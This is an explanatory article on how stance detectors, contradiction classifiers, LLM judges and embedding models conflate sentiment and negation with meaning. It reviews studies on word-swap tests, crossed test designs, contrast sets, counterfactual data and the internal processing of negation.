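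Negative words are more informative about a comment's stance than positive words, which are common on both sides. In the dataset, which has about as many "pro" comments as "con" comments, those with mostly negative words are at least twice as likely to be "con". A model trained on these comments could learn to treat negative words as a sign of opposition.

These figures measure the polarity of individual words, while the SemEval annotators judged tone as a reader would. The dictionary counts "need" as negative and "free" as positive, even in a comment saying that a city needs more parks and they should all be free. Some of the difference between the two datasets may therefore come from how the researchers measured sentiment.

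### The word-swap test

Allaway and McKeown tested whether two models relied on sentiment words. BERT-joint reads the comment and the topic together and passes the result to a small classifier. TGA Net, their own model, adds a component that draws on similar topics from the training data. In comments labelled "pro" or "con", the researchers replaced random sentiment words with synonyms of the opposite polarity until the comment's majority polarity switched. The synonyms came from WordNet, a database that groups words by shared meaning.

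If a model relies on sentiment words, swapping more negative words into "pro" comments should lower its F1 score, and swapping them into "con" comments should raise it. More positive words should have the reverse effects. The table gives the scores before and after the swaps.

| Change to the comment | Expected if the model follows sentiment | BERT-joint | TGA Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pro", made negative | fall | .71 → .69 | .74 → .67 |
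| "Pro", made positive | rise | .71 → .74 | .71 → .70 |
| "Con", made negative | rise | .76 → .80 | .70 → .74 |
| "Con", made positive | fall | .75 → .71 | .75 → .74 |

Allaway and McKeown found that both models relied on sentiment but concluded that TGA Net relied on it less. They based this on the two rows where the words became more positive, in which TGA Net's score changed by one point each time and BERT-joint's by three and four. The other two rows don't support the conclusion. When "pro" comments became negative, TGA Net lost seven points and BERT-joint lost two. When "con" comments became negative, both models gained four.

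Measured in the expected direction, the changes add up to 13 points for BERT-joint and 11 for TGA Net, whose total includes a one-point change in the wrong direction. A difference of two points over four comparisons, with no margins of error, is too small to show that one model relies less on sentiment.

The scores on unedited comments also count against the conclusion, because TGA Net's score dropped more than BERT-joint's when the tone of most words conflicted with the comment's label. On "pro" comments, TGA Net dropped nine points, from .77 when most words were positive to .68 when most were negative, while BERT-joint dropped eight, from .73 to .65. On "con" comments, TGA Net dropped ten points, from .80 when most words were negative to .70 when most were positive, while BERT-joint dropped five, from .79 to .74. The narrower claim that TGA Net is less affected by added positive words fits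 the table better.

### When a swap changes the meaning

The test assumes that replacing words with WordNet synonyms preserves the comment's stance. But most words have several senses, and a synonym may match one the writer did not intend. One commenter complained that certain politicians only "support" tax breaks for billionaires, and the swap turned "support" into "patronize". Another, who opposed guns on campus, pointed out that nobody had cited an armed student who had saved someone from something "terrible". The swap changed this to "tremendous", which makes the argument hard to follow.

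Allaway and McKeown acknowledged that the edited comments were noisy, but they did not report having people relabel them. TGA Net's seven-point drop could mean that it relies on negative words, that it responded correctly to a change in meaning, or that it handled the odd English poorly. If many of the edits did change the meaning, BERT-joint's smaller drop might even be a fault, because the model would have kept giving an answer that no longer fitted the text.

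Bad edits are a less likely explanation for the gains, since they would normally lower a score. Both models improved by four points when "con" comments became more negative, which is the best evidence in the table that they treated negative words as a sign of opposition. But harsher wording can also make a writer's opposition clearer to a careful reader.

New human labels for the edited comments would show how often the stance had changed. Researchers could also replace the same number of words with synonyms of the same polarity. If scores fell just as far, the drop would be due to the editing itself and not the change in sentiment.

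### Large language models

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports a test that leaves the text unchanged. The researchers sorted examples by sentiment, using GPT-4 to label the sentiment in VAST and one other dataset. Language models tended to answer "support" too often for positive texts and "against" too often for negative ones. The researchers summarized the bias as

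Bias-SSC = (1/|S|) × Σ RStd(X_s)

where S is the set of sentiment labels and X_s is the group of texts with sentiment s. RStd is the standard deviation of the model's recall across the stance labels, where recall is the share of texts with a given label that the model finds. If a model finds 90% of the opposing texts in the negative group but only 50% of the supportive ones, its recall is uneven and its bias score rises. In most cases, models with higher bias scores detected stance less well.

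A high score doesn't by itself show that a model relies on tone, because a model that favors "against" regardless of tone will also have uneven recall. Researchers therefore need to check which label the model favors in each group. A model may also be biased for or against a target, and *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) lists this bias alongside the link between sentiment and stance.

In *Finding Common Ground*, Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested stance and sentiment separately. They asked six language models whether each of 1,355 claims from the dataset by Bar-Haim and colleagues was for or against its topic, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The table shows the models' accuracy.

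| Model | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 73.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 73.4% | 71.1% |

Heller and colleagues compared the models' sentiment results with a baseline of 75.2% from the original work on the dataset, and only Gemma 2 9B beat it. This comparison tested how well the models identify sentiment, so it doesn't show that most of them failed to beat sentiment at detecting stance.

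Llama 3 70B was the best of the six models at classifying stance and the worst at classifying sentiment, so it probably didn't determine stance simply by classifying sentiment and converting the answer. The gap between the stance and sentiment scores overstates the difference in difficulty, because the sentiment question had three possible answers and the stance question had only two. A model's answers about sentiment also don't show which features it uses to answer questions about stance.

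### What the errors of newer models show

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on VAST. GPT-5.6 reached an average F1 of 78.1 over the three labels, compared with 66.5 for TGA Net in 2020. All five systems tested without task-specific training did best on "neutral" and worst on "favour". The unrelated topics may make "neutral" easy, as unrelated passages did in tests of fact verification.

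Li and colleagues also tested the five systems on 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations and counted which labels they confused. One system, Jev, is a specialized model that chooses from a fixed list of answers.

| System | Favour and against | Favour and neutral | Against and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 | 301 | 319 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 306 | 303 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 | 368 | 435 |
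| Jev | 373 | 304 | 398 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 | 232 | 479 |

The two stronger models rarely mistook support for opposition. Confusing "favour" with "against" accounted for about 5% of GPT-5.6's errors and 14% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but 39% of Qwen3.8-Flash's.

A model that relies on tone should make this mistake whenever a supporter sounds negative or an opponent sounds positive, but other faults can cause it too. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev had trouble working out how replies relate to earlier remarks. For example, "Exactly, well said" can express support for a claim or opposition to it, depending on what the previous speaker said.

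A system that follows tone can also make errors involving "neutral". *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet that says gender research helps to develop nursing theory. The tweet sounds favourable but takes no stance on the target, the feminist movement. In the SemEval data, about 88% of the tweets that were neither for nor against their target were positive or negative in tone, and a system that followed tone would assign a stance to all of these. It would also tend to answer "neutral" when someone stated a firm position calmly.

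GPT-5.6's 35 confusions of "favour" with "against" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Chinese examples were conflict items. The model misread at most 3.5% of them in this way if there were 1,000, but up to half if there were only 70. Li and colleagues did not label the examples for sentiment, so the number of conflict items cannot be determined from their counts.

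## Writing test items that separate sentiment from the relation

Researchers who write their own test items can choose how many are conflict items. In a crossed design, every combination of relation and sentiment occurs equally often, so half of the items are conflict items. A system that relies on tone alone then does no better than chance.

### Building a crossed design

The researcher starts by choosing the relation and the text whose sentiment might stand in for it. Suppose the test is for contradiction as opposed to entailment, and the suspicion is that the system reacts to the tone of the second sentence. Each item then needs four versions: a positive and a negative contradiction, and a positive and a negative entailment. These are easiest to write if the first sentence contains both good and bad news, as in these two invented premises:

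- Premise A: "The flood flattened the barn, but every horse escaped unhurt."
- Premise B: "The flood drowned every horse, but the barn stood undamaged."

| Second sentence | Sentiment | After premise A | After premise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The horses survived the flood." | positive | entailment | contradiction |
| "The barn survived the flood." | positive | contradiction | entailment |
| "The flood wrecked the barn." | negative | entailment | contradiction |
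| "The flood killed the horses." | negative | contradiction | entailment |

Premise A alone gives all four combinations of tone and label. Adding premise B gives each of the second sentences both labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance. Comparing the tones of the two sentences doesn't help either, because each premise contradicts one positive sentence and one negative sentence. The second sentences also match in length and topic, and none contains a negation word.

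When matching length or style, varying the feature in both directions is safer than restricting it in one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks in which a system picks the better of two answers. RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that a preference for long answers would not raise a system's score. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench instead crossed every pair with three levels of style. A classifier that used only surface features got 54.7% of RM-Bench right, compared with 62.4% of RewardBench.

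Two groups of people then rate the items. One group sees both sentences and labels the relation, and the other sees only the second sentence and rates its tone, so that neither judgment influences the other. The second group should rate tone on a scale, because two negative sentences can differ in how negative they are. "The flood killed the horses" is grimmer than "The flood wrecked the barn", so using premise A alone would make the negative contradictions grimmer than the negative entailments, a difference that premise B reverses.

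Finally, the researcher checks that the two sets of ratings are uncorrelated. If both labels split evenly, the correlation is the share of aligned items minus the share of conflict items. For the 1,000 invented pairs in the first section it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and in a crossed design it should be close to zero. The researcher rewrites items that raters read differently from the writer, then recalculates the correlation, since dropping items can make the ratings correlated again. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports new stimuli written because morality and valence were correlated in the original ones.

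### Reading the four cells

Suppose a contradiction detector gives these results on the 1,000 pairs, counting every second sentence that is not negative as positive:

| Pairs | Number | Correct | Answered "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative contradictions | 400 | 95% | 95% |
| Positive contradictions | 100 | 48% | 48% |
| Positive agreements | 400 | 94% | 6% |
| Negative agreements | 100 | 56% | 44% |

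The detector gets 860 pairs right, or 86% overall. On the 200 conflict items, it gets 104 right, or 52%, give or take about 7 points. If all four combinations were equally common, its accuracy would be the plain average of the four rows, about 73%.

The detector responds to more than sentiment, even though its 52% accuracy on the conflict items looks like guessing. If it always followed sentiment, answering "contradiction" for every negative sentence, it would score 0% on those items. If it followed sentiment with some random errors, it would answer "contradiction" equally often for negative contradictions and negative agreements, so its accuracies on those two rows would add up to 100%. They add up to 151%, and the accuracies on the two positive rows add up to 142%.

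The last column shows how much each factor matters. Changing the relation while keeping the sentiment fixed moves the rate of "contradiction" answers from 44% to 95% for negative sentences and from 6% to 48% for positive ones:

effect of the relation = (51 + 42) / 2 = 46.5 points

Changing the sentiment while keeping the relation fixed moves the rate from 48% to 95% for contradictions and from 6% to 44% for agreements:

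effect of sentiment = (47 + 38) / 2 = 42.5 points

With equal numbers of the two kinds of conflict item, accuracy on them is 50% plus half the difference between these effects, which here is 50 + 4/2 = 52%. An accuracy near 50% therefore means the relation and the sentiment have effects of about the same size. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the data do not show which effect is larger.

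High conflict accuracy can also mislead. A detector that used sentiment backwards, answering "contradiction" for every positive sentence, would get all the conflict items right and all the others wrong. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, therefore treats performance on conflict items as a stress test, not a measure of validity. Even the effect of the relation may come from a proxy that the researcher did not cross with it, such as word overlap.

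Probes need a further check because they produce scores, and a score can mix two properties and still rank every item correctly. Suppose a probe adds 1 for a contradiction and 0.6 for a negative tone. The four combinations score 1.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 0. Every contradiction outranks every agreement, so the AUROC is 1 even on a perfectly crossed test set, although tone changes the score 60% as much as the relation does. Klein shows that this happens for any weight on the second property between 0 and 1. Researchers can detect the mixture by checking whether the score still separates negative from positive sentences within the contradictions and within the agreements.

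Mixtures like this occur in practice. Klein trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised or criticized the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and service agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes with AUROC within 0.01 of the best, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 46% to 89% of the gap between good and bad service. When opinions of food and service were unrelated in the training data, the range was 2% to 28%. A crossed design is therefore useful for training a probe as well as testing it.

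### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", where changing one word makes a true sentence false. Such a pair keeps topic and grammar the same, but it keeps tone the same only if the writer picks words with similar emotional charge.

Other minimal pairs vary sentiment. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compares good news, such as an acceptance to a PhD program, with a neutral description of the same situation, then compares bad news with the same neutral text. A model that detected only the topic would respond similarly to the good and bad news. These comparisons isolate a response to sentiment but don't test for any relation. A crossed design varies both sentiment and the relation, so it can compare their effects.

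Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset makers write contrast sets by making small edits to their own test items. The edits usually change the correct label but keep most of the wording, so any remaining give-away words tend to point to the wrong label. A model is "consistent" on an original item and its edited versions if it gets all of them right.

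One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, tests stance. An original item pairs the claim that uniforms should be worn at school with an opposing remark that uniforms emphasize the socio-economic divisions they are supposed to eliminate. Replacing "worn" with "banned" in the claim makes the same remark supportive. A model that responded only to the remark's negative tone would give the same answer both times, so it would get one wrong and its consistency would be zero.

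RoBERTa's accuracy on this dataset was 90.3% on the original test and 85.7% on the edited items, and it was consistent on 78.8% of the 217 groups. If its errors on the originals and the edits had been independent, consistency would have been about 77%, so the result gives little sign that it ignored the claims. The researchers also tested each other on items they had not edited and scored 91.5% and 90.3%. Other datasets showed much larger drops. On DROP, which requires arithmetic over a passage, the model's F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

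Contrast sets control for sentiment only if their writers design them to. "Banned" is a harsher word than "worn", so a system could get both uniform items right by checking whether the claim and the remark have the same tone. Gardner and colleagues also stress that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model has not learned the task, but not that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit. The sets are fairly quick to write, at one to three minutes per item for most of the datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items.

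### Counterfactually augmented data

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers to make the edits and used the results for both training and testing. For each of 2,500 SNLI pairs, workers changed the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and separately did the same for the premise. They were told to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

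The table shows the accuracy of two models trained on the whole of ordinary SNLI, one of which saw only the hypotheses.

| Tested on | BERT, both sentences | Hypothesis-only network |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 90.4% | 69.0% |
| Pairs with an edited hypothesis | 74.3% | 53.2% |
| Pairs with an edited premise | 54.3% | 15.4% |

Editing the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger later did, is a stricter test than editing the hypothesis because the hypothesis keeps its old cues. Workers who edited the hypothesis could bring back the habits that had made SNLI guessable. For example, "no" was among the words they most often inserted to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. In a test of sentiment, editing only the premise also keeps the tone of the hypothesis the same.

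Training on the edited pairs weakened the shortcut. A hypothesis-only network trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs got 44.0% of the original test pairs right, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs. However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that models trained with edited data generalized no better than models trained with a similar amount of unedited data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. It still recommends such edits for testing. Workers were also free to change the tone along with the label, so edited data can contain the same skew in sentiment as the original.

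### Stimuli without emotion words

In the flood items, the negative words "killed" and "wrecked" appear in negative sentences, so a researcher cannot use these items to separate the effect of lexical polarity from that of the sentence's sentiment. Separating them requires texts that convey an emotion without naming it.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 short stories of this kind, each with a neutral counterpart. In one story about rage, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother co-signed the account, the six transactions are automatic deposits, and the balance has grown by four percent. The characters, objects and length stay nearly the same. A separate set of 48 vivid descriptions without emotional content, such as one of a lathe cutting brass, tests whether a probe is responding only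 to vivid detail.

Keeman checked the stories with three tools. By a dictionary count, the emotional stories contained slightly fewer emotion words than the neutral ones. A transformer classifier gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral ones, so the emotion was detectable from the situation. But VADER, a dictionary-based sentiment tool, also scored the two groups differently, because the emotional stories contained more words such as "death" and "died", which describe events rather than emotions but are still negative. The stories therefore rule out the possibility that a probe is only detecting words like "furious", but not that it is responding to negative words in general.

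Keeman wrote all of the stories, so they may share habits of style that a probe could learn. The positive stories may also be more interesting than their neutral versions, and a probe could respond to that. To use this approach for contradiction or stance, a researcher would have to vary the relation independently of the stories' sentiment, for example by following each story with a neutral sentence that either agrees with it or contradicts it.

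### What goes wrong

An edit meant to change only the sentiment may also change the relation, as some of the word swaps in VAST did. Klein had two language models check each edit and accepted it only if both agreed that it had changed the intended property and nothing else important. The filter accepted 41% of the edits to opinions of food, although people had written those edits. Where human labels were available, it rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the successful ones.

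Two other models checked the accepted edits that added or removed negation in product reviews, and marked 12% to 22% of them wrong. One of these edits had changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary", which is weaker praise. The models also marked some of the correct edits as stilted, which brought the share flagged for either fault to 36% to 42%.

Edits meant to preserve a claim's meaning can also change it. Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific claims with filler, then asked three people whether each new version claimed more than the original. In a first batch of 46 items, at least two of the three said it did for 67.4%, because phrases such as "as is well known" assert something the evidence did not show. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't help, but automatically filtering out such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%.

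Cheerful contradictions and gloomy agreements are also harder to write naturally than the usual combinations. If conflict items sound odd, the oddness may explain low accuracy on them. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticized minimal edits for producing simplistic changes and allowed larger ones, which gave more natural and varied text. But larger edits change more features at once, so the researcher has more to match.

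Editing can leave its own artifacts. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not reliably do this for the SNLI pairs. If all of the conflict items are edited and all of the aligned items are original, a model could treat the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Editing some items in every cell avoids this. Klein also made placebo edits, replacing neutral words with synonyms, and found that these typically moved a probe's score by 1% to 6% of the gap between the two classes. The effect of changing the sentiment has to exceed the placebo effect to be meaningful.

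The most avoidable problem is using too few items. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 conflict items, 10 points with 100 and 31 points with 10. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software package for testing language models that grade text, with about ten samples per test to keep costs and manual review down. Their lowest score for handling paraphrases was 40%, or four out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%.

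Several versions of one item also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items, because a strange premise affects every version. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole groups of related items.

### Do language models that grade text respond to the right change?

Researchers often use language models as judges, and a judge that responds to tone can carry that sentiment proxy into every result that relies on its verdicts. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using two measures similar to the two effects above. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaning-changing edits that change it. Both are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no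 sensitivity.

Three people decided which edits changed the meaning. The researchers then asked each judge for a grade and set that judge's cut-off between verdicts so that its invariance was at least 90%. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (invariance) but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that changed the meaning (sensitivity). They were responding to meaning, since they changed their verdicts about six times as often after a real change as after a harmless one. Sensitivity was higher when a claim became broader, as when "some" became "all" (38.3%), than when it became more confident, as when a writer removed "may" (26.2%). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a sensitivity of 56.1%. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

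The harmless edits in that study changed formatting, formality and word order but not emotional tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes a test of tone, and tone biased all five of its 2026 language-model judges. Out of 100 verdicts, tone changed 38 more than chance would for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29 more for Sonnet 5.5. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 17, so newer models did not do better on this test. The median 2026 judge averaged 9.7 across all twelve kinds of bias in the study.

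In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model changes its verdict when either the response or the criterion is reversed. For each of 493 medical conversations, a model wrote one response that met a given criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of cases. When the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. Some of these failures may be due to faulty responses or criteria, since a small model wrote them and the researchers describe only a qualitative check. The judge is also an old, small model.

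A crossed design can show whether the response to one change depends on another. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. It combined three kinds of change with two kinds of surrounding text and 100 positions, for 4,200 settings across the models. Unrelated surrounding text raised the similarity score in 19 of 21 combinations of model and change, by up to 9.7 points. The models therefore usually gave the same edit less weight when the text around it was unrelated.

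All seven models lowered the score most for an added negation, less for a changed name, and least for a swap of "and" and "or". Negation reverses what a sentence claims, so a judge that follows meaning should produce this order. But a judge that reacts strongly to the word "not" would also put negation first.

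## Testing with negation and antonyms

Negation is an especially good test of whether a system relies on lexical polarity. "The soup was not bad" is mild praise, even though it contains the negative word "bad", because "not" reverses that word's meaning. Adding "not" to "A whale is a mammal" makes a true statement false, and neither version has any emotional tone. Adding a second negation, to get "It is not true that a whale is not a mammal", restores the original claim, although the sentence contains two negation words.

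The table shows how two faulty contradiction detectors would handle such sentences. One skips negation words. The other outputs "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negation word or a negative adjective.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | Skips negation | Reacts to negative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was good. | The soup was not good. | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
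| The soup was good. | The soup was not bad. | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| A whale is a mammal. | A whale is not a mammal. | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| A whale is a mammal. | It is not true that a whale is not a mammal. | entailment | entailment | contradiction |

The detector that follows tone and the one that ignores "not" both get "not bad" wrong, so failing a negation test isn't enough to show that a system follows tone. The whale sentences can distinguish the two faults, because each detector gets a different sentence wrong.

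### How close a sentence is to its negation

Many systems compare texts using embeddings. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPNet, a strong embedding model, gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

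*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared nine embedding models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight placed it closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated as almost identical in meaning, and the ninth gave a tie. But this example is worse than average. Among all pairs that people rated above 0.8 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in about 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in about 52%.

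A single "not" may affect similarity scores even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions gave a higher similarity, 0.98. Models that match text to sound behave similarly. In one model that *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested, negating a sound changed the text's embedding only 12% as much as naming a different sound.

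Truong and colleagues attribute the problem to embedding models learning from the contexts in which words appear. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. A contradiction detector that treats low similarity as disagreement therefore mostly measures whether two texts share a topic and wording. With MPNet, it would be more likely to flag "no doubt" as a contradiction than "hoax".

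Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a check of this kind in a working system. It was supposed to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, by flagging any whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One rewrite turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients into an instruction to administer it, and still had a similarity of 0.96.

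But some of the apparent insensitivity to negation comes from the test data. People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, while they paraphrase it by changing most of the words. When Frias built test pairs this way, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, meaning that every reversal was rated more similar to the original than every paraphrase was. When Frias instead varied word overlap independently of meaning, so that agreements and reversals shared equally many words with the original, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The best two models separated complete reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore reflect the reversal, but differences in wording usually have a larger effect. The test had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain.

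### Repairing the embeddings

Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation for each of 31,000 sentences, along with two hedged versions with phrases such as "probably". They then retrained MPNet to place the negations farther from the original sentence and the hedged versions closer to it. In the global warming example, the similarity between "real" and "hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity between "real" and "no doubt" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

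They also used NevIR, a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own correct document. After retraining, the model ranked the documents correctly for both queries in 40.6% of pairs, up from 8.1%. Random ranking would get 25%. The original model probably did worse than that because it tended to put the same document first for both queries. Retraining also lowered the model's score on general search tasks from 43.1 to 35.8.

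Cao left the models unchanged and re-weighted the numbers in their embeddings. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each position k in the list, so it is possible to calculate how much each position helps to tell a paraphrase from a negation:

v_k = average of (term k for the paraphrase − term k for the negation)

The weight of position k then grows exponentially with v_k. On simple negations, this weighting raised the average accuracy of eight recent models at choosing the paraphrase from 77.3% to 81.9%.

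A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negation with antonyms and requires choosing the correct paraphrase from three candidates. The eight models averaged 59%, while two older ones were at chance. Weights learned from simple negations added only about two points for the recent models, so a fix that works for "not" may do little for antonyms. Weights learned from 200 examples of the harder kind raised their score to 74%.

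### What happens inside a language model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They traced the process most closely in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained a negation.
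2. In the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not a gas", this representation promotes "solid", and for "not in Asia", "America". The researchers found such words in over 80% of examples. In over 30%, the same layers also suppressed words related to the negated concept.
3. Later MLPs turn this into specific answers. After "solid", for example, one component promoted "metal" and "silver".
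4. Meanwhile, other attention heads in the middle and late layers promote words that often occur with the concept, whether or not the prompt negates it. They can produce completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

Later attention layers often override the effect of a negation. Six models chose the right one of two answers for 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in at least 95% of cases, adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction. When Zhou and colleagues blocked the later attention layers from bringing information to the end of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They started the block at whichever layer worked best for each model, which may slightly overstate the gain.

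Newer and larger models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Few people would ask such a question, and a model might treat the "not" as a typo, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary text.

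In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation shifts the activations at the end of the prompt in much the same direction across questions. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer, the one given without negation, in up to 48.6% of cases. In a question about the capital of Spain, the shift makes later attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", while other heads strengthen the category "city". Certain MLP neurons then promote a stock alternative, such as "Paris". One head's attention to the words that identify the answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model answered correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the original answer. Models were also more likely to fail when the stock alternative was the answer they had to avoid.

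Zhou and colleagues found that building a representation of "not Y" mattered more than suppressing Y, while Yoon and colleagues give suppression a central role. The prompts may explain some of this difference in emphasis. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which a model can represent directly, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city.

Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma to exaggerate the change that negation already made to its output. The correction was larger where the original answer was more confident. After training, Gemma changed its answer on 97% of questions in the dataset used for training, up from 58%, and on 85% of questions in five other datasets, up from 47%. It lost almost no general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning gave similar gains, but the model learned to repeat a few stock answers.

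Most prompts in both studies are neutral in tone, so a preference for positive or negative words cannot explain these errors. The errors more closely resemble those of the detector that skips negation.

### A negation direction that the matching score does not use

An embedding can contain negation without the system acting on it, as happens in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP scores a match by taking the dot product of the image's embedding and the text's embedding. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for images using "a" or "no" followed by the name of an object. The two searches ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. In the "no" searches, an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11% of the time.

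The text embedding changes when the query contains a negation. The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Ranking images along this direction alone put those without the object first 70% of the time. The negation has little effect on the match score because the part of the embedding that represents the object is much stronger. Amplifying the rest of the embedding raised the overall figure from 12% to about 66%. This did not work for "neither A nor B", where the rest of the embedding ranked images that contained the objects higher.

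Other teams had retrained five versions of CLIP to handle negation or word order better, and these scored between 9% and 19% on the "no" searches. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that the usual training method doesn't reward a model for scoring an image lower when it contains the negated object. Alshehri and colleagues instead had CLIP estimate the probability p that the object was present and used 1 − p as the image's score. This method reached 88.7%.

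### Kinds of negation as test items

A separate word such as "not" is the easiest kind of negation to add, but a test set that uses only "not" gives little evidence about how a system handles other kinds. Affixal negation is part of a word, as in "unhappy" or "careless". For a test of sentiment, "unhappy" is a weak item because a system can treat it as a negative word without processing the "un-". "Uncarved" is better because it has no emotional charge.

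Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, compared these types on questions about passages that contain negation. Llama3.2-3B answered 56.4% correctly when the negation was affixal and 60.5% when it was a single word. RoBERTa answered 51.3% and 57.2% correctly. Tan and Blanco then trained the models further to predict whether the next sentence in a text would contain a negation. This raised RoBERTa's overall accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0% when the training used affixal negations, and to 65.2% when it used single-word negations.

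The researchers conclude that affixal negation is the most useful kind for training. However, RoBERTa also reached 63.9% after similar training on sentences without negation, so about 10 of the 14 points may be unrelated to negation. When they gave each type the same number of different cues, the advantage of affixal over single-word negation shrank to 0.3 points for RoBERTa, but was 4 points for Llama3.2-3B.

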